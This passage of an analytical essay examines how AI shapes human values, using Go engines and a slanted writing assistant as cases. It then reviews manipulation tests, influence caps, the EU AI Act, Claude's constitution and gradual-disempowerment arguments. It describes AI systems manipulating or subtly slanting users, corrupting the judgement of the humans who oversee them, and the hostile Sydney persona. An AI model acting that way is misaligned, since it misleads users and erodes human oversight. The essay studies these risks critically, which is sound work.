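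If AI takes over most of the proving, this system of credit will be hard to sustain. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Andrew Ng (2026), a doctoral student in Bonn, wants to define a mathematician as someone who works on human understanding of mathematics, and to give credit accordingly. He opposes any use of these models, so he is not adjusting his ideals to suit a tool he likes. People who do use AI have begun to describe their work in similar terms. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a long-sought fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. In a passage quoted in Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they write that AI generated the main ideas, while they checked the argument and then simplified and clarified it.

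Thurston's remark shows that at least some mathematicians valued understanding decades ago, when the profession rewarded something else, so AI may have changed the rewards rather than the values. Mathematicians may also praise understanding now because it is the part of the job that machines seem not to have taken over, much as some Go professionals turned to "human Go" after AlphaGo. András Juhász of Oxford, who admits that he fears for his own job, warns in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that many recent statements confuse such fears with the purpose of mathematical research.

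Standards for impressive results have moved. On 1 September the computer scientist Bill Gasarch said he would write about AI and mathematics once AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and his co-blogger Lance Fortnow thought this might take a while. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them a week later, as Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*. Aaronson's nine-year-old son wasn't surprised to hear that the Riemann hypothesis had been settled. Like today's teenage Go professionals, he will hardly remember an earlier standard.

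### Which problems to work on

Once a theorem has been proved, no one else can be the first to prove it, so a mathematician who wants to be first is competing directly with AI. Go players can always play another game, and they can keep AI out of it. Shin Jin-seo can study with KataGo and then play a person, and the result still matters because neither player has an engine during the game.

One response is to concentrate on asking questions. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at this, and that the great problems carry the names of the people who posed them. One problem that carries Aaronson's name is a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, which AI proved in November. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he jokes that people should listen to him more because his prediction was right. But asking good questions may not remain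 a human speciality for long. In the July interview, Buzzard also said that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, and within a few months that was no longer true.

Others now attempt more than they did before. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes returning to years of notes on questions he had saved for later. When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find mistakes in it, then reads it critically himself. AI seems to have expanded what he can do rather than changed what he wants, since these questions already interested him.

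An unsolved problem also gives people something to struggle with. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. Starting with cubes, he wrote down the differences between successive ones, then the differences between those, and discovered a pattern that holds for all powers. He failed to prove the theorem but learned a lot. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so the problem didn't have to be open for Gowers to benefit from it, as long as he didn't look up the answer. Juhász similarly wants to preserve people's ability to explore mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Leaving the AI off may be harder, since the students at the Go school often failed to do so even with nothing at stake.

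Most of this testimony comes from people who write blogs or talk to reporters, and many of them already had secure positions and reputations. Younger mathematicians may choose differently for reasons that have little to do with AI. Roytburg reports that US federal funding for mathematics research has fallen by roughly 72%, and that admissions to doctoral programmes at top research universities are down 15% this autumn. A student who picks a safe topic under those conditions may be worried mainly about money. Mathematics has a dated public record of what people work on, as Go has of moves. In a few years researchers could use that record to check whether mathematicians write more papers that explain existing results, and whether those with secure jobs changed course as much as those without.

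## How to tell acceptable influence from harmful influence

Even a complete record of how people changed would not show whether the changes were bad, so a test for harmful influence has to look for more than change. Teachers, books and rivals change people all the time. In 1996, criticism from Go Seigen was enough to drive a popular move out of professional Go, and few people would call that manipulation.

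Two cases help compare the tests that researchers and philosophers have proposed. In one, a Go professional studies with an engine and adopts the 3-3 invasion, which his teachers had told him to avoid in the opening. In the other, a woman who mildly favours the death penalty writes about it for four months with an assistant whose suggestions lean against it, and she ends up mildly opposed. Nobody at the company that makes the assistant intended the lean, and she never notices it.

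The writer's case goes further than the experiments with writing assistants, in which the slant was deliberate and people wrote only briefly. However, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots made people judge certain conduct more strictly or more leniently, and that the shifts were still there 14 days later. The paper treats this as a change in core values, but as with the trolley dilemmas, people can change their verdict without changing their values.

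### Whether the person approves

If someone had described these changes to both people beforehand, the professional would have approved, because he studies with an engine to find better moves. The writer would probably have objected to software that would reverse her view of the death penalty without her noticing.

Approval in advance is a poor guide to whether larger changes are acceptable. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change both what people know and what they care about, so they can't judge beforehand how much the experience will be worth to them. Her best-known example is the choice to become a vampire. Everyone who has done it recommends it, but they judge it with the values they have as vampires. Having a child is a more ordinary example. If changes were acceptable only when people could fully judge them in advance, parenthood and much of education would be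 unacceptable.

Asking afterwards creates the opposite problem, because people may approve of a change only because it altered their views. The writer now thinks the death penalty is wrong, so she is glad she stopped supporting it. If the assistant had instead made her a firm supporter, she would be glad of that too. Her approval is therefore almost no help in judging whether the influence was acceptable.

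Jon Elster, a social theorist, described a related problem he called adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. After AlphaGo, some professionals turned to what they called human Go. They may have discovered something they value more than finding the best move, or they may have stopped valuing the best move because they can't match engines at finding it. Their approval of the change doesn't show which of these happened, but it would help to know whether they would go back to searching for the best move if engines disappeared.

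Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, considers whether people should make decisions by their present values or the values they expect to have later. While deciding whether to adopt a child, he came to think of himself as a collective of selves with different values. This is a reasonable way to make one's own decision, but it works less well for judging a product that changes its users, because the product helps create the later selves whose values are then counted. We could give those selves less weight, but we would need some test besides approval to decide which ones to discount.

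AI researchers have run into the same difficulty. Kanwal and Tran propose a requirement called reflective endorsement, which limits how dissatisfied people may be with what happened, judged by their final preferences. The writer's assistant would easily meet this requirement. Sharma and colleagues gave stricter instructions to the model they used to detect distorted values in conversations with Claude. A changed position counted as genuine moral learning if the user had reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that it represented their own values. Requiring reflection is an improvement, but a person can reflect carefully on a one-sided set of arguments.

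Asking people whether they approve of the change would be more informative if they were first told how it happened. The professional already knows that he got the invasion from an engine. The writer might be angry to learn about the slant and still keep her new opinion, since telling people about the bias didn't undo its effect in the experiments. Her anger would be a reason to think the process was wrong, even if the opinion turned out to be right.

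### Whether the person directed the change

The main claim of Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about. Ammann sets aside whether the new values are better, because a person whose values have changed judges by a different standard.

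Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is so bored at a concert that he falls asleep, but he suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love jazz. Finley watches a stream of jazz videos from a recommender and is obsessed within weeks. Ammann distinguishes the cases by how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, but the cult largely took that ability away from Elsa. Finley's case is borderline because nobody forced Finley to watch, but the platform had commercial reasons to make the videos hard to resist.

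A simpler test would be whether the influence engages a person's reason or bypasses it. By that test, the professional's case looks worse than it should, because KataGo never explains its moves. But he can check them on the screen, and he has good grounds for trusting an engine that beats everyone. Similarly, when Daniel started, he couldn't have explained what was good about jazz and had only a sense that there was something to find.

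On Ammann's version, the main difficulty is that the professional can't easily stop using an engine. He chose to study with one, but his rivals use engines too, so giving his up could end his career. Still, professionals have always had to keep up with their rivals, and this pressure leaves him free to think about the invasion and reject it.

The writer reasoned about each suggestion, but the assistant had chosen the suggestions. She could have switched it off at any moment, but she had no reason to because she didn't know her view was changing. Finley could at least see how many of the videos were about jazz.

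One reader objected that a person might sensibly agree to a change that can't be interrupted, much as someone crossing a hanging bridge may be safer not stopping halfway. Ammann is willing to give up some good changes by insisting on legitimacy, because abandoning that requirement could lead to something much worse. The requirement would rule out, for example, pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button worked through some sophisticated process that made the change legitimate for each person.

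The claim also covers preventing legitimate change, which is easier to overlook. A recommender that noticed Daniel's boredom and never played him jazz again would respect his preferences, but it would also make him less likely to come to love jazz.

### Specific things that can be wrong with influence

*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) treats influence as acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrong. It groups the possible properties under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (serving interests other than the person's own).

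| What may be wrong | The professional | The writer |
|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy:** the person doesn't know about the intention to influence, or the means | He asked for the engine's opinion | Nobody intended to influence her, but she doesn't know what the suggestions are doing |
| **Harm** | Little, unless he stops enjoying the game, as Lee Sedol did | Depends on whether her new view is worse, which people dispute |
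| **Agency:** the influence removes options, attaches costs or offers to them, lacks consent, bypasses reason or is hard to resist | Refusing is costly because his rivals use engines | She agreed to help with her writing, not with her opinions |
| **Privacy:** it relies on a misuse of personal information or on mass surveillance | No problem | A problem if the assistant secretly uses personal data to tailor its suggestions |
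| **Exogeneity:** it puts other interests first, or gives one group power over another | The engine's objective is also his own | The company could move many writers' opinions, even if it never tries to |

The table shows what is troubling about the writer's case more precisely than asking for her approval does. It also accounts for scale, which looking at one user would miss. Changing one person's mind may be difficult and unimportant, but small effects on everyone who uses a popular product can add up. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues cite the view that the power to influence so many people can be objectionable even when nobody uses it.

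An influence can match an entry in the table and still be acceptable. A surgeon harms a patient to heal him. A robot that hides stroke patients' true progress may help them recover, and someone who follows a recipe gives up some agency on purpose. Designers can use the framework as a checklist, but they still have to decide how serious each problem is.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues discuss intent separately. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of doing good, even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. On this view, an accidental slant in an assistant's answers is easier to excuse than a deliberate one. But the excuse holds only if the good is worth the harm, and a company that never measures how its assistant affects opinions can't know whether it is. The company also can't claim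 that the effect was unforeseeable, because several experiments have already tested slanted assistants.

### What people want to happen to their own preferences

People have wishes about their own preferences. Franklin and colleagues (2022) distinguish meta-preferences, about which preferences to have, from preference-change preferences, about how those preferences form. A writer might be content to oppose the death penalty and still resent having picked up the view from an autocomplete tool.

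Franklin and colleagues call for a new field, preference science, to study how preferences change and which changes are permissible. Its experiments would vary people's skills, behaviour and surroundings and measure what they prefer, whereas behavioural research usually measures only what they do. To judge permissibility, they draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influences interfere with autonomy because people unaware of them can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. This standard rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and character planning (deliberately shaping one's own desires).

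The professional passes Colburn's test because he can say exactly where he got the idea of the invasion. The writer fails it because, if asked why she opposes the death penalty, she would repeat the arguments without mentioning the assistant. The test may be too demanding, though, because many people absorbed their moral views from their parents long before they could examine them, and can't explain how they came to hold them either.

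Franklin and colleagues point out that serving the preferences people would have if they were calm and well informed does not avoid these differences, because that standard also depends on meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true wishes emerge in emotional moments, and they would not accept a standard based on calm reflection.

Researchers can at least ask people what kinds of influence they accept. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users. Many of them wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias, with some fearing a Western or right-wing slant and others a "woke/liberal" one. The researchers classified the wishes people expressed, and some of the other 82% may also oppose such influence but not have thought to mention it. The figure also concerns only AI that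 tries to persuade, so it doesn't show what people think of unintended changes in their values or thinking.

A company could ask each user what influence they would accept, since people differ. Shin Jin-seo accepts that an engine will reshape his game, while Lee Sedol found that prospect intolerable. But these wishes can change with use. In *PRISM-X*, the share of participants who wanted personalised guidance from AI grew over two years, during which many of them began using it daily. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference (a preference about what to prefer) shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who vaguely wishes he liked opera may still want his assistant to play pop.

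### Limiting how much a system may change people

In *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper posted online in July 2026, Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the amount of influence as well. They represent a user's preferences at time t as θₜ and compare two systems: π, the one under examination, and π₀, a baseline. The gap between them is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here E stands for the expected preferences under each system, and d is some measure of the distance between them. The proposal caps the sum of these distances over the whole period at a budget B, and each individual distance at a maximum, δ_max.

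Suppose that the writer's support for the death penalty starts at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. At the end of each of the four months with her assistant, it stands at 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4. Let B be 3 and δ_max be 1.25. The result then depends on what would have happened under the baseline:

| Baseline | Her support under the baseline | Gaps | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 5 | Breaks both caps |
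| A balanced assistant that shows her both sides | 5.75, 5.5, 5.25, 5 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2.5 | Passes |
| A competitor's assistant with the same lean | 5.5, 5, 4.5, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Passes |

The writer and her assistant are the same in every row. Under the first baseline, any effect of the assistant counts as influence that needs limiting, while under the last, a company may influence its users as much as its competitors do. Choosing a baseline therefore settles much of the moral question, and we can't use a formula to choose one.

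The professional's result would likewise depend on the comparison. His new opening is very different from what he would have learned from books, but hardly different from what he would have learned from a teacher who uses KataGo.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the right baseline depends on the context. Minimal intervention may suit some products, while a human tutor may be a better comparison for an educational one. They also say that a baseline of no intervention fails when someone's existing preferences involve harm, as with addiction or discrimination. A program that helped a smoker quit would change his behavior greatly relative to that baseline, and a strict cap on influence could stop the program before he quit.

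Baselines may also go out of date. As more people write with AI, it will become harder to say what an ordinary person would think without it. A company that used typical users as its baseline would treat any influence AI had already had on them as normal.

The formula has other problems. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but it limits how far a user may be from the baseline, so a system could move someone the full distance in the first month. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to how much the gap changes from one step to the next. The budget depends on how long a change lasts as well as how large it is, so a gap of 1 that lasts five months uses as much of the budget as a gap of 5 that lasts one month. And because the formula compares expected preferences, a system that is equally likely to push someone to either extreme can appear to have no influence. Kanwal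 and Tran offer the mathematics as a sketch, and these faults look repairable.

A distance also can't show whether a change was for the better, so the proposal includes other requirements. One prohibits systems that are expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences. Moral disagreements don't count as factual errors. The writer's assistant would break this rule if it gave her false crime statistics and she believed them, but probably not if it gave her true ones that all favoured one side.

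Still, unlike tests that look for manipulation, a cap covers influence that is a side effect, because nobody has to prove what the system or its designers intended. Companies could also estimate the average gap by experiment. In the studies of writing assistants, the people who wrote without AI were in effect the baseline.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some forms of influence, but only under several conditions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) examines the wording that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. That wording prohibits systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not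 otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. The law adopted in 2024 kept these basic conditions.

Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman object that the Act's ban protects behaviour but not preferences. A system that changes what people want now could escape the ban if the harmful effects on their behaviour appear only much later. They propose that the Act also prohibit AI that purposefully and materially distorts preferences.

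The professional's engine is plainly legal under either version, and the writer's assistant probably is too. The writer read each suggestion, so the influence wasn't subliminal in the usual sense, which requires a stimulus that people don't notice. It might count as subliminal under a broader definition favoured in the article, which includes influence whose effects on a person's values are likely to go unnoticed. But it would be hard to show that turning against the death penalty had caused significant harm.

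Adding preferences to the Act would do little to protect her, because the proposed ban covers only purposeful distortion and nobody meant to change her mind. It would help more against a company that set out to change its users' tastes. Even then, a regulator would face the baseline problem, because it would need some idea of what users would have preferred without the distortion.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

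Companies can set stricter rules for themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and the company uses it in training. Several of its rules resemble the tests above. Relying on Claude is acceptable when users do so in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. When Claude tries to change a person's mind, it should use evidence, sound arguments, or accurate and relevant appeals to emotion.

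Askell and colleagues also consider it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is attempting to influence someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if they found out. This test is close to explaining the slant to the writer and seeing how she reacts, but it applies only to attempts to influence, so it would miss an accidental slant.

Another passage is more relevant to her case. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Askell and colleagues therefore want it to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, encourage independent thinking, and favour approaches that don't lead to "a homogenization of views". Claude may still give its opinion and say when a claim is false.

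The rule about balance is a default, and companies that build products on Claude can switch it off. The constitution's example is debate practice, where everyone expects one-sided arguments. But these companies are not allowed to use deceptive tactics that could harm users. That prohibition should cover a writing tool with a hidden political slant, but someone would first have to decide that a change of opinion counts as harm.

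Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as its constitution intends. The legal scholar Yuval Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution avoids some hard questions, such as what happens when Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to helping people know what to trust. Reliance on Claude could produce such a conflict. Under the constitution, Claude should not encourage more reliance than is good for the user, but Anthropic earns money when people use Claude and also decides how much reliance is too much.

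## Whether the influence amounts to a safety risk

Most methods of keeping AI safe rely at some point on human judgement. Raters compare answers, engineers decide whether a model behaves well enough to release, and regulators decide whether to step in. If AI systems change what these people value, their approval becomes weaker evidence that the systems are safe.

### When AI changes the people who check it

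Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this problem in two short posts in December 2018, now listed under the heading *Human-AI Safety*. A machine learning system may work well on inputs like those it was trained on but fail on unusual ones, especially ones designed to fool it. Dai started from this known weakness and saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust.

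One of Dai's examples is a computer game that turns out to have evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first helps, and whether saving still helps if they never intend to resume. Most people have no settled answers because nothing in their lives has prepared them for these questions, so a persuasive adviser could easily supply the answers.

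An AI adviser could do harm without meaning to. A user might ask for the best moral argument on some question and get one that is wrong but almost impossible to resist. A system trying to learn what people want most could instead find what they are least able to refuse. Dai treats deliberate manipulation as a separate problem and thinks the manipulator has an advantage, because it is easy to test whether someone has adopted a new value but hard to specify how manipulation differs from a useful argument.

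One AI safety researcher replied that people can reason explicitly, notice that a case is strange and distrust their first reaction. Such reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but thought that both could fail at once and suggested that cults had exploited this. Another researcher accepted the problem but thought it more important to get AI to do what its users intend, partly because such AI could later help people work out what they really want. He added that badly designed systems could do a lot of damage before then.

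Dai's argument is strongest for questions that nothing outside human opinion can settle. A Go engine's advice can be checked independently, because a bad move loses games even if players have come to like it. An assistant's medical advice can be too, though the results may take years to appear. Advice about how to treat a parent or what to do with a life is checked mainly against people's opinions, which the advice itself may have changed.

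### A model in which helpful advice narrows people's choices

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, go further than Dai. They argue that a system that faithfully does what people intend will tend to leave them with less control over their lives, because simplifying what people want is often easier than satisfying complicated wishes. They also cite research showing that people can feel in control when they aren't, and therefore don't expect users to notice the loss.

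They define a person's agency at time t as

Fₜ = Σ f(gᵢ,ₜ)

Here gᵢ,ₜ is one of the goals open to the person, and f rates how much it would add to their well-being and how achievable it is. A penalty factor, ζ, multiplies a goal's new value whenever that value has fallen, because a plain sum would let a big gain on one goal offset the loss of another. The AI should then choose the action with the highest total of two terms: how well the person would rate the action, and this penalised agency summed over everyone the action affects.

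The penalty has no effect when an action makes a goal impossible, which is the case it is meant for. Suppose someone has two goals worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 12 but makes the other impossible, reducing its value to 0. The plain sum rises from 10 to 12, and the penalised sum is also 12 + ζ × 0 = 12. Subtracting the lost value instead would give 12 − 5 = 7, so the action would count as a loss. The mistake is easy to fix and doesn't affect the main idea, which is to score agency separately from approval.

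Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the danger with three simulations. In the first, a person chooses at random among four actions:

| Reward | Chance of getting it | How often the AI ranked the action best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% |

All four options give the same reward in the long run. An AI that had accurate data on 10,000 choices and their rewards still favoured some options over others, because chance variation in recent rewards skewed its estimates.

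In the second simulation, the person's values drift at random, and after 10,000 steps the person still chooses all four actions about equally often. The third simulation adds an AI that recommends whichever action it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation makes the person value that action slightly more. This effect is only 1/200 as large as the random drift, but the person ends up choosing one action almost every time.

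A rough calculation shows how such a small nudge can matter. Random drift goes up as often as down, so most of it cancels. If each random step has size 1, a value typically ends up about 100 (the square root of 10,000) away from its starting point after 10,000 steps. Over the same 10,000 steps, nudges of 1/200 that all go the same way add up to 50. The nudges also favor whichever option is already ahead, so they can make a chance lead last.

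The researchers programmed the nudge to change the person's values, so the simulation can't show that real assistants do this. The simulated person also earned more reward with the AI than without it, so whether losing the other three options was bad depends on whether unused options are worth keeping.

Professional Go openings narrowed similarly, but KataGo doesn't update its ratings when players copy it. In this respect it resembles another version of the simulation, in which the AI had information only about the person's original values and the narrowing was weaker. A system that keeps learning from its users' latest choices is closer to the version in which only one action remained.

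Mitelut and colleagues argue that designers have to make protecting users' freedom an explicit aim, since users won't reliably penalise a loss they can't feel. This is their answer to the objection that a good assistant would protect that freedom anyway, because someone who asks for a cure for cancer doesn't intend to lose control of their life in exchange. They admit that calculating every action's effect on everyone's future is probably impossible, and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. That would catch gross abuses but help less with a writing assistant whose autocomplete leans slightly one way, because people could argue endlessly about whether such a slant violates freedom of opinion.

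### How institutions could come to need people less

The broadest version of the worry concerns whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that people steer institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they can't run without them, and this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Their argument that AI could remove it runs as follows:

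1. **The economy.** People earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers lose to those that don't, and less money reaches ordinary consumers.
2. **The state.** Governments depend on citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Taxes on AI companies could replace the first, and AI systems could replace the second.
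3. **Culture.** Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to carry them. A custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch, an idea can also spread because machines reproduce it easily.
4. **Each makes the others worse.** Companies that profit from AI can lobby governments and influence public opinion, and a change in opinion makes the next law or purchase easier.

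Changed values enter at the third step, and their effects spread because culture influences what people buy and vote for. A population that has grown fond of AI companions and used to relying on AI judgments may see little reason to limit either. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some people are already trying to reduce the stigma attached to romantic relationships with AI. In this account, the harm can occur even if no AI system seeks power and each does what its owner asked.

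Their clearest example of culture that exists partly in machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the stories ended up in the data used to train later models. Sydney did little harm, but a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company.

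Most of this argument would hold even if nobody's values changed. A translator who loses her job to AI loses some economic influence without any change in her values. Changed values matter mainly in explaining why people wouldn't notice what was happening and stop it.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, add an intermediate step in which people with AI assistants compete with people without them, before AI competes with people on its own. If the assisted teams do work that reflects their own values less well, but still win, important work will come to reflect less of what people care about. Professional Go players face the same competitive pressure, since they can hardly give up engines while their rivals use them. But using an engine doesn't make their play reflect their values less well, because the engine is built to pursue the same result they want.

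Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly extended the scenario. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an imagined world around 2049, where values that support human welfare vanish "not through suppression but because they fail optimization". This account is speculative and provides no evidence that such values are fading now.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use before governments stop needing their citizens. It compares the danger to that in oil states, which get most of their revenue from oil instead of from people's work. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia better illustrates what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, where people may live comfortably but have little say.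 The tax could also backfire by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, because a government funded by AI revenue depends less on its citizens.

### What critics say about gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these scenarios every feedback loop makes things worse and society doesn't resist. People have resisted new technology in the past. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers recently went on strike over AI. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI differently.

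This is a fair criticism of how the scenario treats people, but it offers limited reassurance. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He expects serious conflict between people who depend on AI for a living and people it has displaced, and such conflict can also end badly. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they think automated surveillance and policing could make it ineffective.

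Another objection, which the podcast host Rob Wiblin put to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is that people will own the AI systems and so keep the profits. In an online discussion of the paper, Kulveit answered that ownership can become a formality. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how they are spent. A critic replied that kings didn't lose their power gradually. Charles I lost his in a civil war and was then executed. The comparison supports the idea that formal power can become empty, but does little to show that this would happen gradually.

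*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow danger is easier to handle than a sudden one, because people will understand it better as it develops and can use AI to help them respond. The essay also warns that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. Both points assume that people can still recognise a bad outcome. If using AI has changed what they count as bad, more time may not help.

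### Ordinary learning

Go provides good evidence for being less worried about this influence. Professionals play better openings than they did before engines, hobbyists far from Seoul or Beijing can get expert answers at home, and women no longer depend on admission to men's study groups. Players have always learned by copying stronger players such as Go Seigen, so it would be odd to call it corruption when they copy an engine such as KataGo.

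Societies have also survived much larger changes. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the printing press changed culture enormously, and that for most of history many cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Human values have never stayed fixed, so expecting AI to leave them exactly as they are would be expecting something unprecedented.

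A society can suffer greatly before it adapts, though. Jedlička notes that printing helped spread the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the long series of conflicts that included the Thirty Years' War. Many people died before Europe adapted to print, and those who now judge that it turned out well do so with values that print helped form.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier technologies only carried culture between people. A printer needed someone to write a pamphlet and someone else to want it, while AI can take over the writing, the choosing and some of the reading. The difference is real, but so far it is one of degree. In Go, engines now produce many of the new ideas, but human players decide which to use, and the games that spectators follow are still between people.

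### A harm for teachers and regulators

Another view is that the harm is real but should not be classed with catastrophic risks. The cases with the best evidence are fairly ordinary. People become surer that they were right in a quarrel, writers pick up a slant from autocomplete, and doctors may get worse at spotting growths. Schools, medical training and consumer law already deal with problems of this size. Treating these problems as threats to civilisation could delay simple remedies, such as making doctors practise without AI.

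Some major reports divide the subject in a similar way. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, it lists risks to human autonomy and effects on jobs under "systemic risks", and loss of control under "malfunctions". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) covers autonomy in the same section as cultural flourishing and child safety, and security in another.

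A systemic risk can also be catastrophic, so these headings don't determine how bad the harm could become. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a catastrophe and describes it as an unintended result of many systems acting at once. According to the paper, much of prevention will consist of managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Teachers and regulators would therefore have a large part in preventing it, whichever label is right.

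Consumer protection works best when customers know that something has gone wrong. The users of slanted writing assistants mostly thought the suggestions were balanced, so they saw nothing to complain about. Small effects can also add up, even when hardly anyone has grounds for a lawsuit. If an assistant moved 2% of voters from one side to the other, a 51–49 vote would become 49–51.

### How far Go resembles everything else

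Go engines and general assistants differ in ways that pull the comparison in different directions.

| | Go engine | General assistant | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed by the rules | Often part of what the user is asking about | Go is a poor guide to changes in people's aims |
| Score | Every game has a winner | Many questions have no agreed answer | The improvement in Go may not carry over |
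| Users | They chose to study with it | They may only want an email written | Go is a mild case |
| Communication | Moves and percentages | Arguments, sympathy and praise | Go is a mild case |
| Training | Games against itself | May include users' reactions | Go is a mild case |
| Pressure to follow it | Strong, because rivals do | Often weak | Go may exaggerate the effect |

The Go program KataGo helped make professional openings more alike, even though it can't argue or flatter. A system that can do both, and whose makers reward it for pleasing people, has more ways to influence its users, so in these respects the effect on Go players is probably a low estimate of what general assistants could do.

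But the engines mainly changed how Go players try to win, and the players already wanted to win. Changes in openings and changes in values may have different causes, so the engines' effect on openings doesn't show that a stronger influence would change players' values. A player can switch openings overnight after seeing a percentage, but he can't use a percentage to decide whether to give up Go and spend more time with his children. The Go records contain nothing comparable to an assistant that will discuss that decision with him for as long as he likes.

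The hopeful result is just as hard to apply to values. Professional players improved by copying an engine because it played better than they did, as game results showed. If a billion people adopted an assistant's view of when to forgive a friend, we would have no comparable way to tell whether they had improved.

Professional Go is also unusually easy to influence. Its few hundred players know one another's games and compete for the same prizes, and some of them spend most of the day with one program. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and more than a billion people now use AI. These users speak different languages, ask about different things and can choose between rival systems, and many will ignore the answers they get. An influence may therefore not spread as completely among them as the 3-3 invasion did among Go professionals.

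### What would have to be true for a catastrophe

Changes in users' values could harm many people without causing the kind of catastrophe Kulveit and colleagues describe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it, though they might remain numerous and prosperous. Changes in users' values would lead to permanent disempowerment only if four conditions held together.

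AI systems already have enough users to influence a whole society, but the size of the effect on each user is uncertain. Severe cases, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion, can ruin lives but are probably too rare to change how a society thinks. A slight bias in millions of everyday answers would be more likely to do that, but no study has yet measured its effect over years of normal use.

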